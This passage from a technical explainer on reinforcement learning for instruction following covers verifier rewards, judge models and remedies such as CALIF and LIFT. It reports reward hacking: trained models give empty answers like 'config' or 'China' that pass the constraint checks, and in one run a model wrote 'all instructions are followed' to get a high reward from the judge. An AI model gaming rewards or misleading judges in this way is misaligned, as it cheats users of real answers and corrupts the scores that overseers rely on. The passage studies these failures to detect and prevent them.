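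Rewarding only what code can check raised IFEval by six points but lowered CFBench by four. Using QwQ-32B for everything lowered scores by only two or three points, which is surprising given how badly it judged hard constraints in the first test. A judge that is often wrong may still push training in the right direction, since each update averages over many responses. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering, lowered IFEval more than using QwQ-32B for everything did. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking several soft constraints in a single pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

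This reasoning takes a lot of computation. QwQ-32B ran on eight H800 graphics processors and took about 180 seconds to score a batch of 512 responses, around 80% of the time for each training step. To reduce this, the team trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge scored a batch in 120 seconds on one processor, using a twelfth of the processor time. The model trained with this judge scored 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 77.1% when the same small judge was used without the extra training.

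### Choosing the training prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues studied how the choice of prompts affects transfer to new constraint types, using only constraints that code can check. Preparing such prompts takes four steps:

1. Write constraint templates, each with its own checking function. The team wrote 29 new types and added the 25 from IFEval. They kept IFBench's 58 types out of training.
2. Fill in the variables, such as the number of sentences, and attach one or more constraints to an existing request.
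3. Remove contradictory combinations. The team kept a dictionary of the types that conflict with each other.
4. Check the constraints against the request. One IFBench template asks for exactly N numbers in the response. With N set to 1, nobody could show the working for the printer problem.

A dictionary of conflicting constraints can't catch problems of the fourth kind. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a human check for such problems in the test prompts, but most of their training runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, far too many to check cheaply by hand. VerIF's method largely avoids the problem because each prompt was built from a response that supposedly already met all the prompt's constraints.

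Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training set steadily improved IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores.

The range of values used in training also mattered. For a test that sets a maximum of 1 to 20 sentences, training on maximums of 20 to 40 gave worse results than training on the test's own range. A wider range that included the test's values did as well as the matching range, and often better. When the team left out one category of constraints at a time, IFEval scores dropped most without length or keyword constraints and changed little without letter case or format constraints. Developers should probably add varied length and keyword constraints before more formatting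 rules.

The full recipe raised a preference-tuned Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The much lower IFBench score shows that transfer to unseen types is still limited. Untuned base models did better on IFBench when trained with a template that asks for reasoning first. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7, compared with 45.9 for its instruction-tuned version. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, but the base models could also write up to 10,240 tokens, five times the limit in the standard setup, so the extra length may have contributed.

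One experiment tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary by comparing GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. With the same prompts and checking functions, GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67. On IFBench the gap was only 30.6 to 29.3, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar constraint types.

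### Partial or full credit

Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the model meets each one independently 70% of the time. A rollout then has a 0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%, chance of meeting all five. With all-or-nothing credit, the other 83% of rollouts get no reward, including the 36% of all rollouts that miss only one constraint. With fractional credit, the reward is the share of constraints met, which averages 0.7.

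Whether a 17% chance of full credit is too low depends on group size, since GRPO needs rollouts with different rewards within a group. In a group of 16, the chance that no rollout earns full credit is 0.832¹⁶, or about 5%, so nearly every group is useful. If the model meets each constraint only half the time, 3% of rollouts earn full credit, and 60% of groups have none that do. All-or-nothing credit therefore becomes impractical suddenly as constraints get harder or more numerous.

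Fractional credit avoids these empty groups but hides which constraints failed. One rollout may miss the comma ban and another the closing phrase, and both get the same score. It also pays as much for an easy constraint as for a hard one. (A reward with few distinct values can cause other trouble when GRPO computes advantages, which a later section covers.)

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether all-or-nothing or fractional credit works better. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick using a judge that checked responses against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each prompt. All-or-nothing credit raised the share of test responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, and fractional credit raised it only to 53.6%. They suggest that fractional credit may pass on more of the judge's mistakes about individual criteria.

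However, their table gives 55.7% as the average for an equal mixture of the two rewards, while the three category scores average 52.8%. With fractional credit, the model scored much higher on multi-turn prompts than on single-turn ones, the reverse of every other result they report, so those two scores may be swapped.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, found a small advantage for fractional credit. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on seven benchmarks. Fractional credit scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, usually by less than two points. Model size could explain the disagreement. Maverick met every criterion on half the test prompts before training, so it probably earned full credit often enough to learn from it. Smaller models may need the extra signal that fractional credit provides.

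### Relabelling failures as successes

A December 2025 method by Zhang, Yao and colleagues keeps all-or-nothing credit but gets more successes from the same responses. If a response fails, the training program deletes from the prompt the constraints that the response broke, then adds the response to the training batch as a success for the shortened prompt. The original prompt and the failed response also stay in the batch.

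Rollout C in the printer example contained no commas but added "Hope it helps." after the required phrase. Relabelling removes the closing-phrase constraint, so C counts as a success under the new prompt, which only bans commas, and as a failure under the original. Because the two prompts differ only in the constraint C missed, the difference in reward gives the model a training signal specific to that constraint. Relabelling can't make rollout D successful, because D met both constraints but got the arithmetic wrong.

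For each prompt, the team sampled six responses and selected two failed responses to relabel. Early in training, they favoured responses with high entropy, meaning the model's probability had been spread over many possible tokens. Later they gave more weight to responses that met more constraints. The table shows the share of prompts on which the trained models met every constraint.

| Starting model | Test | Before | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Relabelling |
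|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| | IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| | IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| | IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

Relabelling beat both ordinary rewards on all six rows, and on five of them it beat fractional credit by about four points. Relabelling randomly chosen failures kept only part of this gain. With random selection, Llama scored 79.9 on IFEval, barely above its score with fractional credit, so much of that model's gain came from the selection rule.

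One technical drawback of relabelling is that the model trains on a response with a different prompt from the one it was answering. The clipping rule from the first section compares a token's probability under the new prompt with its probability under the old one, and these can differ a lot before any update, so more tokens get clipped. The model still learned faster per prompt with relabelling than with fractional credit.

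### Correcting the bias towards easy constraints

Relabelling can't teach a constraint that the model never meets. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (August 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of one point per constraint met. Easy constraint types improved reliably, but some types with very low initial accuracy hardly improved. The model could collect most of the available reward without learning the hard types.

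This imbalance matters because users need every constraint met. Suppose one model meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, again independently. It meets all five in 17% of responses. A second model always meets three of them and meets each of the other two 25% of the time. Its average is also 70%, but it meets all five in only 6% of responses. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared groups of responses with the same average compliance, the more uneven groups had fewer complete successes. Much of that pattern follows from the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about how models learn, but it shows why an average can hide the problem.

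To fix this, they first find the constraint types that the model meets less than half the time and collect up to 100 successful responses for each. If 32 attempts produce no success, they add a one-sentence instruction to the prompt to focus on that constraint first. They then fine-tune the model on about 900 such responses, which makes successes common enough for the model to learn from them during reinforcement learning. Collecting 500 responses per type generally gave worse results than collecting 100.

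The second stage gives a larger reward for meeting constraints that few rollouts meet. If K rollouts answer a prompt with N constraints and nⱼ of the rollouts meet constraint j, each of those nⱼ rollouts receives (1 − nⱼ/K)/N for it. In a group of 16, the weight before dividing by N is 0.125 for a constraint that 14 rollouts meet and 0.875 for one that two meet. A second term rewards meeting pairs of constraints that rollouts rarely meet together. For each pair a rollout meets, the program divides the number of rollouts that meet both constraints by the smaller of the two individual counts and subtracts the result from 1. It then averages these values and multiplies the average by a factor α, which the team set to 2.

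| Strict per-prompt accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, IFBench | Qwen3-1.7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | 67.6 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| One point per constraint | 35.1 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 90.0 |
| With fine-tuning first | 39.2 | 88.3 | 43.1 | 91.2 |
| With fine-tuning and scarcity reward | 44.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 | 92.9 |

The largest gains came on IFBench, whose constraint types were absent from training. However, no version of the model ever satisfied any constraint in one category, which includes tasks such as copying the text between two character positions.

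The published pair term also has a flaw. It averages only over the pairs that a rollout met, so meeting an extra constraint can lower the reward. For example, in a group of 16 rollouts with three constraints, eight might meet the first constraint, eight the second, and 15 the third. Suppose only two meet both the first and second, and one of those two is the only rollout that misses the third. That rollout gets 0.33 from the first term and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 from the second, a total of 1.83. The rollout that meets all three gets only 0.35 + 0.67 = 1.02, because two easy pairs lower its average. The results suggest that such cases don't dominate training, but dividing by the number of all possible pairs would prevent them. The pair term could also be left out, since the first term alone still clearly beat a reward of one point per constraint.

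### Rubrics, checklists and self-judging

Many requirements are too specific for a fixed set of constraint types. For example, a user may ask for a list of hiking trails sorted by duration, with two trails from an earlier answer replaced. Developers can break such a request into yes-or-no questions and have a judge answer each one.

He and colleagues relied on human labour to build their compliance reward. Experts wrote thousands of rubrics, which the team used to train a model to write more. Annotators also checked responses against rubrics and explained their decisions, and the team trained a judge using about 19,000 prompts. The judge's agreement with human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without special training, so using an existing model as the judge may work nearly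 as well.

Even the better judge was wrong often enough for the model to exploit it. In early runs, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to give a high reward. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd artefacts such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim only with examples. The reported gains also depend on o3-mini's judgments, which are about as unreliable as those of the judge used in training.

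*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) builds checklists without human annotation. Small models generated answers of varying quality to each request, and a larger model listed the ways those answers could fail and turned them into a weighted checklist. A judge model scored each item from 0 to 100. If a program could also check the item, the team averaged the two scores. They used the results to choose pairs for DPO, so the study doesn't show how checklists work under GRPO.

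For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full compliance on FollowBench, a test with increasing numbers of constraints, rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The strict per-prompt score on IFEval barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%. The judge scored every item 25 times to reduce noise. This took 92 hours on eight H100 processors for the 130,000 requests, compared with about three hours for training. Scoring each item five times cut the judging to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

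The code and the judge made different mistakes. The checking program gave full marks to a jumble of fragments from several languages when the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish. The judge gave the same response 0 when working from the checklist, but 100 when asked for a single overall score. Code improved results for the instruction-tuned model but lowered them for the base model, whose full compliance on FollowBench was 51.7% with code and 55.3% without. Automatically written checks evidently need testing before they go into a reward. Even with the checklist, some models outlined an answer instead of giving it, so the team added a general requirement to address the request directly.

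In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on signals from the models themselves instead of an outside judge, which saves the cost of annotators and stronger models. Many of the same researchers extended the idea in *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses four copies of one model. One adds constraints to a request, another filters out contradictory prompts, a third answers, and a fourth judges the share of constraints met. The copy that writes constraints gets a higher reward when the answering copy fails, so the prompts get harder as the model improves. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 73.9% to 78.6% on loose per-prompt IFEval, compared with 75.9% when the constraint writer stayed fixed.

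A model that misunderstands a constraint may also approve its own wrong answer, and no outside check will correct it. Rewarding the constraint writer for hard constraints also risks giving it some reward for contradictory ones that the filter misses, because no answer can meet them all, however well the answering copy does.

### Reasoning scores after compliance training

Several of these teams tested mathematics before and after training on compliance alone.

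| Compliance training | Starting model | Maths test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| | | Omni-MATH | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| | | Omni-MATH | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | Tülu 3 after preference tuning | GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
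| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 86.8 | 88.2 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VerIF leaves general abilities unaffected, which is roughly right, although the reasoning model lost 1.4 points on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems and the hardest test in the table. The changes on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, are too small to distinguish from noise. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren and colleagues also report that reasoning held up, and *SEIF* describes general abilities as mostly preserved. He and colleagues evaluated their rubric-trained model only on instruction following, and Viswanathan and colleagues' five main benchmarks cover instruction following and general conversation, so neither study establishes how its reward affects reasoning.

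These results look better than those of Wei and colleagues, whose compliance-only training harmed performance on AIME. Wei and colleagues started from base models, whereas every model in the table had already been fine-tuned, which may have made it less likely to stop working through problems. AIME problems are also much harder than GSM8K's, so a loss of careful reasoning would show up there first. None of the tests in the table attached constraints to the maths problems, so they can't show whether joint success improved.

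Pyatkin and colleagues found a much larger loss outside mathematics. Their Tülu 3 model became much better at meeting constraints, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped by about a point. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

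## Preventing answers that comply but do not help

That drop likely occurs because a compliance verifier checks only the constraints, so the score does not depend on whether the response answers the request.

When an IFBench prompt asked for exactly five numbers in the response, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier counted five numbers and gave full credit. Without the constraint, the model wrote a substantial explanation. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three other models score both answers from 1 to 10 on how well they met the request. The average score was 9.33 without the constraint and 2.00 with it. The model could have met the constraint without dropping the explanation, since an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

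Every frontier model in the comparison answered the requests well without a constraint, but the models with the highest compliance lost the most quality when the prompt included one. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, measures instruction following by IFBench compliance alone, so its scores don't reflect these losses.

### Evidence that training makes answers emptier

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the problem in their own runs. They had GPT-4.1 judge how well responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts answered the request, with the constraints removed from the prompt. On both test sets, GPT-4.1 scored the model higher before compliance training than after.

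Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. They compared three DPO checkpoints with the RLVR checkpoints that followed them. In all three pairs, the RLVR checkpoint complied more but gave worse answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance reward, because OLMo 3's RLVR stage also trained on other tasks.

Their own training runs do isolate it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The training data was 95,373 prompts released with IFBench, each with one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Average compliance on IFBench (loose, per prompt) rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in all five settings.

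In one test prompt, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. After compliance-only training, the model put the marker before each of the four names but defined none of them. The verifier passed this response, but the judge gave it 1 out of 10.

Another user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The model already met this constraint before training, with a short explanation that scored 7. After training, its complete response was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1. Both responses earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the explanation. The one-word response is also safer because it can't repeat a word.

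Such losses were common. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the response complied both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where training turned a failure into a pass. The largest losses came on constraints about individual words, which had been hardest for the models. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

### How far to trust the quality scores

Model judges gave all of these quality scores, and there are no human ratings to check them against. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge unless otherwise stated. Its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and it compares the response only with the request.

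This setup probably overstates the loss of quality on some prompts. One IFBench constraint requires the model to choose from a list of options and give no explanation. A perfect response is a few words long, and a judge that doesn't know about the constraint may mark it down for lack of depth. So even an ideal model could lose some quality points as its compliance improved.

The same objection is much weaker when a response complied both before and after training. The earlier response shows that a better answer was possible under the same constraint, so the fall of 1.26 points in these cases is stronger evidence of harm than the larger fall of 2.05.

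### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward is missing. If x is the request, c the constraints and y a response, the probability of the response given both the request and the constraints is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms of the rest leaves two terms to maximise:

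log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The verifier reward is a proxy for the first term, which is high when the response meets the constraints. It includes no proxy for the second term, which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without the constraints.

For a hard constraint, the first probability is either 1 or 0, so the formula keeps only the compliant answers among those a model would give to the request without the constraint. A model asked only to define four musical terms would almost never list them without definitions, so that answer should rank very low.

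The obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the reward. The reference model, the same fixed copy that the KL penalty uses, can supply it. The training program runs the finished response through this model, with the constraints removed from the prompt, and reads off the probability of each token. It then averages the logarithms:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and π_ref is the reference model's probability for each token, given the request and the tokens before it. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B's responses averaged −1.50, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. After compliance-only training, they averaged −5.91, or about 0.3% per token.

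Adding this average directly to the reward caused a different failure. Yoon and colleagues gave responses that met at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ). The average log-likelihood rose to −0.68, but the responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became full of repeated phrases. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the verifier alone.

Averaging over tokens explains why repetition increases the reward. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every extra token and so favours short answers. Averaging removes this penalty on length. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average.

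### Rewarding likelihood within limits

Yoon and colleagues' method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a response for falling within a range of likelihoods instead of maximising likelihood. Each prompt has its own range, which the developer sets before training:

1. The reference model answers the request with its constraints. The average log-likelihood of this answer, given the request alone, is the lower bound ℓ₀.
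2. The reference model answers the request without its constraints. The average log-likelihood of this second answer, again given the request alone, is the upper bound ℓ₁.

The lower bound represents how well the model fitted its answer to the request before training. If a response falls below it, the model may have neglected the request to meet the constraint. The upper bound represents a normal, unconstrained answer. A response above it is even more predictable and may be padding.

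If r is the share of constraints that a rollout meets and ℓ is its average log-likelihood, the reward has three parts:

- If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the reward is r.
- If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the reward is r + α, provided r is above 0.
- If ℓ is above ℓ₁, the reward is 0.

The bonus α is 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose the bounds for the musical definitions are −1.6 and −1.0, and the model writes four rollouts. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

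| Rollout | ℓ | Constraint met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the four names after "!?!?" | −5.2 | yes | 1 |
| Lists and defines each term after "!?!?" | −1.3 | yes | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Repeats one definition many times after "!?!?" | −0.6 | yes | 0 |
| Defines each term after ordinary bullets | −1.2 | no | 0 |

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −1.00 and −1.00, so it reinforces the empty list almost as strongly as the proper answer. The bonus matters much more once every rollout complies. If two rollouts are empty lists and two are proper answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. A bonus of 0.001 would give nearly the same advantages, which may explain why CALIF preserved quality at every value of α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

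Sometimes the answer written for the constrained prompt is the more predictable of the two, which puts ℓ₀ above ℓ₁. This leaves no range for the bonus, so the program gives r up to ℓ₁ and 0 beyond it.

To test whether both bounds are necessary, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B without one or the other.

| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
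| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The lower bound matters most. Without it, empty answers earn the same bonus as full ones, and the result is much like training on the verifier alone. Removing the upper bound reduces quality less, but responses grow longer and more predictable.

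Each bound comes from a single sampled answer, so an unlucky sample could set it too high or too low. The team checked whether this mattered by sampling eight answers of each kind and using the ends of the resulting confidence intervals as bounds. Narrower and wider ranges both gave results close to the original ones.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

Across the five settings, CALIF raised average compliance from 26.98% to 34.64%, while quality barely changed, from 4.51 to 4.59. Verifier-only training raised compliance to 44.93%, about ten points higher, so CALIF's gain was less than half as large. Some of those ten points came from useless responses like "config". Others were probably real improvements, but the two averages don't show how many.

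GPT-5.6 Sol compared responses from CALIF and the verifier-only model to the same prompts. It preferred CALIF's response in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the verifier-only model's in 222. The other 213 were ties, including the cases where swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict.

Three tests score responses against written criteria, including criteria about content. CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on these tests, while verifier-only training did so in 14. Model judges score these tests too, but they assess both the constraints and the content, which avoids the main weakness of the quality scores.

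A stronger KL penalty is a remedy that takes less compute, but it left almost no gain in compliance. Raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.05 in verifier-only training restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98, but compliance ended at 23.00%, less than a point above its starting level.

CALIF needs two sampled answers per prompt before training, about 191,000 for this dataset. During training, it adds at most one pass through the reference model per rollout. Most GRPO runs with a KL penalty already keep that model in memory, and scoring a finished text is much faster than generating one.

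The method depends on the starting model answering the bare request well. Likelihood is also a poor measure of correctness, since a fluent solution with one wrong digit can easily fall within the range. For a maths problem, a known answer gives better protection against empty responses, as the next section explains.

### Asking another model about the answer

A more direct approach is to have a second model score the response's quality. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model that predicts human preferences, and applied it only to rollouts with a positive verifier reward. If the reward model's score was above 7, roughly its average over many responses, they added 1 to the verifier reward. Otherwise they subtracted 0.5. On a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good compliant answer would earn 2, a poor compliant answer 0.5, and a non-compliant answer 0.

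This brought the Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, close to the 33.5 it had before compliance training. But its IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 with the verifier alone and 25.5 before training. The run also used 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. CALIF raised the same starting model to 29.78 on IFBench, although the two scores may not be based on the same version of the measure.

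*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made the second check a requirement. A judge model identifies what the user wants and checks whether the response provides it. The response gets a reward of 1 if it passes both this intent check and the constraint checks, and 0 otherwise. A response that meets the constraints but doesn't provide what the user wants therefore gets the same reward as one that breaks them.

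To measure the effect, they wrote trap instructions, which invite the model to take a shortcut. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a program looks for responses that copy the placeholder instead of supplying a title. Other traps test for dummy list entries, copied section markers, and trivial repetition such as "p p p" to reach a required length.

The intent check lowered the share of traps the model fell for from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only checking scripts, the share peaked at 65.74%. A 7-billion-parameter judge also reduced the problem substantially, while a KL penalty without an intent check did not. A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the team's models trained with it.

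These results don't rule out losses of content. With the intent check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 60.67% to 73.33% on FollowBench's format constraints but fell from 57.60% to 48.80% on its content constraints. The 32-billion-parameter version improved slightly on content, so the problem may be limited to smaller models.

Guo and colleagues also removed mathematics, code and logic tasks from their training data because they had no reference answers for them. Leaving these tasks in lowered the general average over 12 benchmarks by 4.78 points. Evidently, judging whether a response attempts to answer can't replace checking whether the answer is correct.

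Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a judge-based reward under matched conditions. Tülu 3 reached a quality of 5.43 and compliance of 26.89% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 5.23 and 29.78% when trained with CALIF. The judge used the same scoring instructions in training as in the evaluation, which gave it an advantage on quality. The results are close, so CALIF's lower cost is probably the better reason to choose it.

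### Writing the content into the constraints

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) changed the prompts so that the constraints also cover the response's content. Its tasks ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. For example, in a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to trace the event's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A judge model checks the first two requirements, and code checks the last two.

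Limiting each constraint to one section makes the judge more reliable. The team compared its judgments with human labels on 305 constraint-response pairs, including 78 failures. Given the full prompt and response, the judge accepted 292 of the 305 pairs. When it was given only the relevant part, its F1 score, averaged over passes and failures, rose from 0.54 to 0.73. It still accepted 45 of the 78 failures, so a model trained with it may find many mistakes to exploit.

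Goldstein and colleagues' scoring formula can give more than half the maximum reward to a response that meets every formatting constraint but has no meaningful content, although they say such a response would earn almost nothing. The formula gives 10% of the reward for following the outline and 90% for the average score on all other constraints, including those that code checks. If half of these other constraints are about content, a response that fails all of those but meets everything else earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A response that also covers the content can earn nearly twice as much, which may be enough to steer training in the right direction.

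They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks (LIFT-Train) and, separately, on IFBench's training data (IFTrain), which rewards only constraints that code can check.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

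IFTrain produced many empty answers. For one prompt, the model had to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution without using any word more than four times. Its full response was "China", which earned the maximum reward. For another, it had to give the number of solutions to an equation, with quotation marks nested three deep. It responded with a long run of ascending numbers in quotation marks and also earned the maximum.

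LIFT-Train avoided this collapse, but it taught the model little about new constraints. Its largest gain was on its own test, which uses the same scoring function as the training reward. Its gains on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench were less than a point, too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets also differ in topics and format. To narrow the difference, they trained on a version of LIFT-Train with no outline, where every constraint applied to the whole response. Responses stayed at a reasonable length, which suggests that the protection comes from the content constraints rather than from limiting constraints to sections.

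### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost during training | Test | Before | Verifier only | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model condition | A reward model scores the compliant rollouts | IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| Intent check | A judge on eight additional processors | IFEval | 72.6 | 90.0 | 83.7 |
| CALIF | One pass through the reference model | IFBench | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
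| LIFT-Train | One judge call per content constraint | IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |

The 90.0% for the intent check probably comes from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the other figures in its row. Only the CALIF row averages several models. The LIFT-Train row compares different training data as well as different rewards.

All four remedies end with lower compliance than training on the verifier alone, but this doesn't make them worse, because the verifier also counts empty answers as successes. A fairer comparison would use the share of responses that both comply and answer the request. AdvancedIF comes closest to measuring this, since its strictest score requires a response to meet every criterion in an expert's rubric. On its single-turn prompts, CALIF raised this score by 1.2 to 5.2 points in the five settings, while verifier-only training changed it by between −5.6 and +3.5 points.

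CALIF therefore has the best evidence for the resources it needs, though that evidence comes from one team and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A reward model or an intent check makes more sense when the starting model doesn't answer the bare requests well, since CALIF's bounds would then preserve poor answers.

### Signs of empty compliance

A rising reward does not show that a run is healthy. In the IFTrain run, the reward had reached its maximum by step 180, while the median response length on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 by step 390. With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

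Some prompts call for short answers, so Goldstein and colleagues also tracked the share of responses that had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. The share reached 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390 with IFTrain, but stayed at 0% with LIFT-Train. An auditor should check what such responses leave out before counting them as failures.

Length can also change in the opposite direction, as it did when likelihood was used directly in the reward. Repetition is then a better sign of the problem. In that run, the share of distinct two-token sequences in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.713 to 0.177, while CALIF kept it at 0.698.

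A developer who has kept the starting model can use it to compute the average log-likelihood of responses given the request alone. A steep fall suggests that responses have drifted away from the request, and a steep rise suggests padding. This requires no judge, so the developer can track it throughout a run.

A judge's ratings are most informative on prompts where the model complied both before and after training, because a drop there can't result from newly meeting a constraint. The auditor should break these ratings down by constraint type, since an average that includes easy formatting rules can hide a collapse on harder constraints about individual words. Reading some of the highest-scoring responses also helps, because a response of just "China" or "config" is easier to recognise than a small change in an average.

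Trap instructions are a further test, as long as they are not used in the reward. Guo and colleagues kept theirs separate because a model trained on them could learn to avoid those particular patterns but keep using similar shortcuts elsewhere.

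## Combining correctness and compliance in one reward

When a problem has a known answer, the training program can check whether a response solved it. An empty response such as "That is the total" fails this check, so the developer doesn't need a judge to detect it. How much the failure affects training depends on how the developer combines the correctness and compliance scores.

Let c be 1 if a rollout's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the rollout meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Three simple rules are:

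- Sum: r = c + f
- Product: r = c × f
- Conditional bonus: r = c + 0.5 × c × f

With the conditional bonus, a correct answer earns 1 point, and compliance adds half a point only if the answer is correct.

### Three rules applied to the same group

The printer problem from the first section shows how the rules differ. Rollouts A, B and D are unchanged, and a new rollout, E, replaces C. E writes "1,250", so it is neither correct nor compliant. Each cell shows the reward, then the advantage GRPO computes from it.

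| Rollout | Sum | Product | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and compliant | 2 → +1.41 | 1 → +1.73 | 1.5 → +1.35 |
| B: correct only | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 | 1 → +0.58 |
| D: compliant only | 1 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −0.96 |
| E: neither | 0 → −1.41 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −0.96 |

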